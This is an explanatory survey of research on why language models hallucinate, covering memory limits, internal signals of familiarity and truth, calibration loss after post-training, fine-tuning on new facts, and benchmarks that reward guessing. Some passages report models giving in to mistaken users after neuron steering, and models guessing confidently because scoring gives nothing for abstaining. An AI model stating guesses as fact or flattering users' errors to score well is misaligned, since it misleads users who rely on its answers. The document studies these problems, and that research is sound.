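$$C_{\text{rules}} + C_{\text{selection}} + n\log_2\frac{1}{\beta} \;\le\; C$$

where $\beta$ is the share of false claims that it accepts. Suppose a model has 12 million bits for a million arbitrary facts. If it uses all of them for the facts, it has 12 bits for each and may accept as few as one false claim in 4,096. If learning the rules takes 9 million bits, 3 bits per fact remain, and it must accept at least one in eight. A model can therefore get better at reasoning and worse at rejecting false birthdays. Rules also save memory, because a model that knows them does not have to store each grandmother separately, but they can't help with facts that follow no rule.

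Xu and colleagues looked for this competition by training small transformers on invented relations resembling family trees. They set the threshold just low enough to accept every true statement, then counted how many false versions of arbitrary facts were also accepted. At a given model size, more false versions were accepted as the number of rules rose from 16 to 6,400, while larger models accepted fewer.

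However, the rise may come from poorly learned rules rather than weaker memory for the arbitrary facts. With more rules and the same number of training examples, each rule had fewer examples. The threshold also had to accept every statement derived from the rules, so a single derived statement with a low score would lower the threshold and let more false claims through, even if the model remembered the arbitrary facts equally well. The researchers did not measure the three parts of the budget directly, and they describe the evidence as qualitative.

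### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues this using diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, and a longer version of the argument makes each model wrong about infinitely many. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same method and concludes that hallucination is pervasive rather than exceptional.

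The proof is valid, but its "right answers" are chosen to contradict the models, so it doesn't show that any model must be wrong about birthdays or capitals. It also doesn't show that errors are common, because a model can get infinitely many questions wrong and those can still be a tiny share of the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point.

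The argument also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the argument with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model generates fails to meet the request, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure too. A refusal does not complete the task, but it is not a plausible falsehood presented as fact.

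Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. Their bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated as a model of text. In the birthday example, it says "I don't know" in the 20% of cases where the text would give an unseen date, so $\delta$ is about 0.2 and the lower bound on its error rate falls to zero. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and even this depends on their assumptions about unseen facts and calibration.

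Guo and Li's result does not assume calibration, so abstaining more often doesn't avoid it in the same way. To abstain at the right times, a model needs memory to store which claims are true. A model that rejects every claim needs no memory and makes no false claims, but it has no recall. Guo and Li show that for any recall above zero, the memory needed to eliminate false claims grows without limit as the number of possible claims grows.

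The memory needed per fact grows slowly, though, as the number of possible claims increases. If each of the 160 million possible names in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies has 365 possible birthdays, and 100,000 of these name-birthday pairs are true, an exact list of the true ones needs about 21 bits per fact. Doubling the number of possible names adds only one bit per fact. At 2 bits per parameter, each birthday takes about ten parameters. A model could therefore know a limited set of facts perfectly and decline all other questions, if training devoted enough of its parameters to those facts. Guo and Li, and Xu and colleagues, both point to another solution, which is to let the model look facts up in an external source instead of storing them in its parameters.

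## Whether internal signals show that a model does not know

A model that has stored no facts about a basketball player could decline to name the player's team, but only if its hidden states distinguish players it has facts about from players it doesn't. Researchers have found signals that make this distinction, but signals that reveal a wrong answer about someone familiar are harder to find.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

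Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the other names. They compared the model's hidden states at the last token of known and unknown names.

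For this they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each vector $d_j$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, usually called a feature. Its activation $a_j(x)$ is zero for most inputs, so researchers can infer what the feature responds to from the inputs where it isn't zero. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They used its lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that separated known from unknown names only for films would score low.

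The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, including "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

The researchers then changed these features in the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from every matrix that writes to the hidden state greatly reduced refusals. This removal is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction than the results from adding vectors, because the added vectors were about twice as long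 as the hidden state. Effects in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

The dictionary came from the base model, so instruction tuning seems to have used a signal that next-word training had already produced. The signal also affects recall, since raising the unknown-name feature made the attention heads that extract attributes attend less to the name. But raising it only slightly changed the model's answers when it was asked directly whether it knew someone. The 2-billion-parameter model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names.

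### A default refusal and what switches it off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, declines questions about unfamiliar people. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, its reply was an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of such a sports figure.

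The researchers drew attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers other features and the probability of the next token. They describe the following mechanism:

1. Features related to sport raise the probability of naming a sport.
2. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which favour an apology. This happens whatever the question is.
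3. The tokens of the name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
4. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The fourth step doesn't happen for Batkin, so the model apologises. The model declines by default, and recognising a name cancels the refusal, so it does not have to detect that a fact is missing.

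When the researchers raised the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words like "Underspecified". But raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers say they have found only part of the mechanism.

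The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. The experiment does not establish whether the model had stored one of his real titles and failed to recall it.

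An internal "I don't know" signal can also appear when the model has the answer. In another example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, asking a Claude model to play a preschool student made this signal more active, although the model could answer the question by default.

### Asking the model about its own answer

A model can recognise a name and still give a wrong answer about it. To test whether a signal tracks correctness, researchers use it to score each answer and measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gekhman and colleagues' $K$ makes the same comparison, but only between answers to the same question. AUROC usually compares answers to different questions, so a score can achieve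 a high AUROC just by detecting which questions are easy for the model.

A rough calculation shows what the numbers mean in practice. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them keeps a share

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

of the right answers and rejects the same share of the wrong ones, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.9 gives 82%, and 0.7 gives 64%. A model that used the second score would still state 36% of its wrong answers, and would withhold 36% of its right ones.

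The simplest way to score a model's answer is to ask the model whether it is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, then gave the model the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model assigned to (A) "P(True)". With 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably calibrated for their largest model (52 billion parameters), and the answers it rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers in general. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%.

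The model's judgement on short questions improved when it was first shown five of its sampled answers, perhaps because disagreement among them is a sign of guessing. Models of every size judged a smaller model's answers more accurately than a larger one's. This makes sense because a model's own errors are answers to which it assigns a high probability.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". The AUROC for the largest model was:

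| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to other tasks, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. On the stories, they were low almost everywhere. The model might also have learned only which questions are hard for anyone, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so at least a little of the signal was specific to the model.

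### Directions for true and false statements

Researchers have also looked for truth in a model's hidden states. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 models to label simple statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", true or false. They replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacing the states at the end of the statement and at its full stop made the model more likely to answer "true", so information about the whole statement seemed to collect there.

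From these states they calculated a direction by subtracting the average for false statements, $\mu^-$, from the average for true ones, $\mu^+$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Changing hidden states along such directions could make a model treat false statements as true, and the reverse.

A direction like this might only separate probable text from improbable text. For statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave the statement. With "not" inserted, the correlation was -0.63, because the country the model gives the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A direction that works for both kinds of statement must therefore represent something other than probability.

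Larger models came closer to having a single direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a smaller model, or an early layer, may represent something like how closely two terms are associated, as Beijing and China are. That association stops matching the truth when a statement contains "not". BERT made a similar error when it completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

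The researchers deliberately chose facts that the models almost certainly had stored, so their results show that a model can represent whether a statement agrees with what it has stored. A model has nothing stored to compare with a claim about Michael Batkin.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why next-word training would produce a direction that separates true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, then telling them apart helps the model predict what comes next. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false.

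More recent work has found several such directions instead of one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that these directions emerge in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning, and that telling the model to evaluate correctness changes them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some directions work across many kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, while others work for only one. The similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well each worked on the other's kind of statement.

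### Where the error signal appears in an answer

Judging prepared statements is easier than catching a model's own mistakes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. They found a strong signal immediately after the question. It weakened as the model wrote, then peaked at the words that determine correctness, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The AUROC for two instruction-tuned models was:

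| Score | Mistral, trivia | Llama 3, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Lowest output score of any token in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the whole response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

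At the end of the question, the model has not yet written anything, so a probe there can only detect whether the model tends to get such questions right. On trivia, a probe at this point already achieves most of the final score.

However, the internal signals do carry some information about whether a particular answer is correct. When Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question where the model showed no clear preference for the right answer. The candidates all answered the same question, so its difficulty can't explain the gain. Gekhman and colleagues got a much smaller gain from the same method, but they averaged it over all their questions.

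The probes transferred poorly between tasks. Most scored above 0.5 on datasets they had not been trained on, but the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success. The probes rarely beat the model's own output scores, and when they did, it was mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise kinds of error from a model's hidden states. The probes detected scattered guessing much more reliably than persistent mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 where repeated sampling produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

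### Wrong answers that look like recall

Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago but was born in Honolulu. A model that gives Chicago as his birthplace is wrong, but its error reflects a real association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's internal signals differ between such errors and correct recall.

Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

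In the unassociated errors, little information moved from the subject to the final position. The hidden states there stayed fairly similar to one another, because they mostly reflected the wording of the prompt. In right answers and associated errors, information about each subject spread the states apart, and the two groups overlapped. The AUROC for telling each kind of error from right answers was:

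| Score | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the final position | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Their rule for sorting errors produces part of this finding, since it counts an error as associated only if it depends on the subject more than a typical right answer does. They point this out when discussing the model's attention, and they found the same similarity between associated errors and right answers when they altered the hidden states directly. But a probe score of 0.69 is above chance, so the hidden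 states contain some information that separates these errors from right answers.

Familiarity, uncertainty and truth are therefore different things to detect. A familiarity signal distinguishes Obama from the obscure Conti, while an uncertainty signal shows whether the model clearly favours one city or gives several similar probabilities. Neither would reveal that Chicago is the wrong answer for Obama's birthplace, because Obama is familiar and the model may strongly favour Chicago. To detect that error, the hidden state would have to represent that he was not born there. That would be enough for the model to withhold the answer, but not to replace it with Honolulu.

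Guo and Li's theory predicts this kind of error, in which a false claim gets the same score as a fact, but Cheang and colleagues did not test whether limited memory caused the errors they studied.

Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects, which people probably ask about most. Training the model to refuse did not solve the problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it could not distinguish these last two groups.

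### Neurons that predict errors

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in individual neurons of the MLP layers. They trained a classifier on trivia answers, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero and left fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Across six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 70 to 84% of trivia answers using these neurons, compared with 56 to 68% using equal numbers of random neurons. Its accuracy was 66 to 76% on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as the medicine "volor pri octacap", its accuracy was 72 to 97% for five of the models but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

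Raising the activity of these neurons generally made the models accept more false premises, give in more often to mistaken users and comply with more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues therefore think the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. If so, these neurons too would signal something other than whether an answer is true.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version. They could again predict errors, with an AUROC of 0.811 for Gemma on trivia. But they used only questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none, which makes the task easier. They selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three datasets, and none was selected for all three. Of the 22, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, so many other neurons could have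 predicted errors equally well.

Their evidence that the neurons cause errors is weak. Switching them off in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas an increase would have supported the claim. Their selection could include neurons that predict right answers, which may partly explain the drop. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so more than half of the drop did not depend on the choice of neurons.

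### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Some recent probes score much higher. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report an AUROC of 0.952 for a linear classifier on controlled pairs of examples, and found that removing a single direction reduced detection to chance. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reports 0.904 to 1.000 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both sets of probes were tested on data that resembles their training data, so they may rely partly on differences in style between true and false examples.

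Detectors do worse when the questions differ from those they were trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained neuron classifiers for five models in each of six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The domains included judging the mood of financial news, answering moral questions and finding security flaws in code, so the drop shows that a detector trained on one kind of task fails on another. It is weaker evidence about how detectors transfer between subjects within factual recall.

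Cavus and colleagues tested that more directly, using Gemma and three sets of factual questions. Their trivia classifier scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The biomedical classifier scored 0.969 on biomedical questions but only 0.626 on trivia.

Even these scores overstate how useful a detector would be on new questions, because AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers. A model also needs a threshold to decide which answers to withhold. With the threshold from its training data, the biomedical classifier had a balanced accuracy of 50.2% on trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier trained on search questions ranked biomedical answers well, with an AUROC of 0.809, but its balanced accuracy was only 54.0%. To reset the threshold for a new subject, a developer would need answers from that subject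 already marked right or wrong.

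## How post-training and decoding produce confident wrong answers

A forward pass ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a process called decoding, a separate program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. The reader sees only the chosen tokens, so an answer that had a probability of 0.31 looks just like one that had 0.99.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

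$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and sampling at a temperature near zero gives the same result as greedy decoding.

The choice matters in Yeom and colleagues' example of Saint Basil's Cathedral, where the wrong first token, "Mos", has a probability of 0.312. That is higher than the probability of any single token that could begin the right answer, but lower than their combined probability of 0.501. At a temperature of 1, the program would start the right answer in about half of its attempts and the wrong one in less than a third. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability before rescaling. The square is 0.097 for "Mos", while the squares for the three main right tokens (0.244, 0.131 and 0.115) add up to 0.090, so the program becomes more likely to start the wrong answer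 than the right one.

### Right first tokens and wrong answers

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the first tokens of the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. They counted such errors on 3,000 trivia questions per model, using greedy decoding. Results for six of their nine instruction-tuned models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Right answers | Errors that were commitment failures | Errors that also began with a wrong token |
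|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 8.3 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 29.4 | 32 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 36.4 | 41 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32.8 | 33 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 44.7 | 47 | 10.2 |

The researchers conclude that larger models more often give wrong answers about facts they have stored. The share of these commitment failures rises steadily with model size. Measured as a share of all questions, they also rise, from 13% for the smallest Llama model to 26% for the largest.

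But in most commitment failures, as with "Adam Levine", only the beginning of the answer matches the right one. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the second token usually matched too, as when a model answered "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". These cases don't show that the model favoured the right person at any point. A few more failures may come from the marking, which counted an answer as wrong if it contained none of the listed forms of the right one.

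The last column avoids the problem of shared first tokens, and its numbers are much smaller. For the largest Llama model, it covers 170 of the 3,000 questions, so even a perfect remedy would raise accuracy by less than 6 percentage points.

Yeom and colleagues suggest a decoding program that groups tokens by the answer they begin and picks the most likely group. That would produce the right answer for Saint Basil's Cathedral, but it would help the largest models less. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a single token had on average 99% of the right answer's probability in these cases, so grouping would add almost nothing to it. The wrong token was on average 1.45 times as likely as all forms of the right answer together. Small models and base models more often split the right answer's probability across several tokens.

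Models can also be confidently wrong when they demonstrably have the correct knowledge, as documented by Simhi and colleagues (2025), whom Yeom and colleagues cite. A program that withheld only low-probability answers would let these errors through. The errors are less surprising given the WikiProfile results, in which a model could state a fact in response to one prompt and get it wrong in response to another.

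### Why post-training breaks calibration

Confidence in wrong answers seems to come more from instruction tuning than from model size. In instruction-tuned models, among errors that began with a wrong token, the average probability of that token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen family and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama family. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed near 0.30. The comparison is imperfect because base models often start their replies with filler words, so their first token may not be where the answer begins.

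A simple calculation shows why post-training could have this effect. Suppose that, given everything a model has stored about Conti, his birthplace is Florence with a probability of 0.4, Rome with 0.35 and Naples with 0.25. Next-word training gives the lowest loss to a model that outputs exactly these probabilities. Reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, instead makes responses more likely if they score well. If a right answer scores one point and the model gives answer $v$ with probability $q(v)$, its expected score is

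$$\sum_v q(v)\,p(v)$$

Keeping the original probabilities gives an expected score of $0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$. Always answering Florence gives 0.4, the best possible expected score. Training therefore pushes the probability of Florence towards 1, although the answer is still right only 40% of the time. Real post-training usually also rewards other things and limits how far the model can move from its starting point, so the change is less extreme.

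OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less calibrated afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts, which cover only the choice between the letters A to D, not answers in the model's own words.

Poor calibration is not always a fault, because a model that abstains where the training text would give an answer is also miscalibrated. Post-training can shift probability towards refusals, as it apparently did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or towards a single guess.

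Some tests ask models to state their confidence in words or numbers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, most models had a calibration error above 70% in mid-2025. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues warn against reading calibration error as a hallucination rate, because a model that answers every question wrongly but always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

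### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Post-training can also make a model worse at facts it used to get right. Researchers had suspected that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with closed-book questions, sorted by whether the model could already answer them. Training on new facts first reduced errors and later increased them, and errors rose more when new facts made up a larger share of the training data.

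Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment to look for the cause. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was always right and unknown if it never was, and left out everything in between. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

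In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format of the questions, and accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop. The researchers also repeated the training with only some of the parameters free to change. Final accuracy, in per cent, was:

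| Training | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only, all parameters | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| Known and new facts, all parameters | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Known and new facts, MLP layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Known and new facts, attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

When training updated only the attention layers, the model learned how to answer but hardly any new facts, and it kept most of the old ones. This fits the view that models store facts mainly in their MLP layers, although attention layers can store facts too, as they did in Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLP layers.

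Zucchet and colleagues saw the same damage in small models trained on invented biographies. Fine-tuning on new people quickly lowered accuracy on people in the original training data, well before the model had learned the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented this.

### Why new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The model may learn to answer even when it has not stored the fact. It may run out of room, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts about similar subjects, as in a linear associative memory.

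To separate these, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-back facts about real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4 points, however many facts the model was taught.

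An associative memory would behave this way. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes Milan's score for Greece by

$$\eta\; u_{\text{Greece}} \cdot \Big(u_{\text{Greece}} - \sum_v p(v)\,u_v\Big)\,(e_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot e_{\text{Milan}})$$

where $e$ stands for the vector of a place and $u$ for the vector of an answer. The first part is the same for any new place in Greece that the model predicts equally badly. The last part is the overlap between the two places, and it determines how much of the change reaches Milan. If enough such steps add up, Greece overtakes Italy.

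Kaplan and colleagues also made names that were partly random. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar each kind of name was to real cities in the model's last layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on held-back facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
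| Two pieces replaced by random ones | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but the sizes fit less well. In the theory, the damage depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. This product is about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places and about 200,000 for a million random identifiers. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they did less, possibly because all hidden states share a large common part, which raises every similarity without making places interfere. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict the order.

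The evidence against the other explanations is also incomplete. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3 billion bits. The experiment could hardly have filled it, although it does show that a model can forget facts even when it has room for them. A habit of guessing is harder to rule out. The model may have learned to guess only about things that look like the new places. If those places had random identifiers as names, the habit would not affect its answers about real cities.

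There is some evidence that the effect reaches beyond similar subjects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become much more likely even in irrelevant contexts. In the associative memory, this would raise the score of "Greece" for many inputs at once.

Whatever the cause, Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. During the rest of the training, they penalized differences between the model's output probabilities and the copy's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model learned almost as many new facts as before, but accuracy on the held-back facts fell by only about 2 points instead of 15. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well.

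These experiments used far more new facts than ordinary instruction tuning does. When the researchers trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, accuracy on held-back facts ended 7.4 points below the best level any run reached, but only 2.6 points below where the model had started. The penalty on output probabilities turned that 2.6-point loss into a 3.1-point gain, and the model answered people's requests at least as well, judging by another model's preferences.

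Kaplan and colleagues count a fact as forgotten when the model no longer gives the right answer, but they acknowledge that training may have damaged recall of some facts without erasing them from the parameters.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A model without a reliable answer can still write "I don't know". In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. None of them wrote "I don't know", and all three gave wrong answers: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

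Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so it always beats abstaining, even for a birthday where $p$ is 1/365. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering becomes

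$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

The researchers checked ten widely used tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

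Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a comparison. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues ran both models twice, once with the plain question and once with an instruction to make a best guess. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
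| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

o4-mini answered more of the plain questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.09 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also missed few correct answers by abstaining. When it had to guess, it answered about 62% more of the questions, but only about one in eleven of these extra answers was right.

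This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause it, because the experiments didn't compare a model trained for accuracy with one trained with a penalty for wrong answers. Developers can penalise wrong answers in training even if public tests don't, and GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions suggest that OpenAI did something similar. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that abstains more looks worse on the tests that influence which models developers choose and release. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive, since a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

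### Telling a model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tried this in February 2026 with four leading models. They also gave each model a simple check against hallucination, in which it answered every question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

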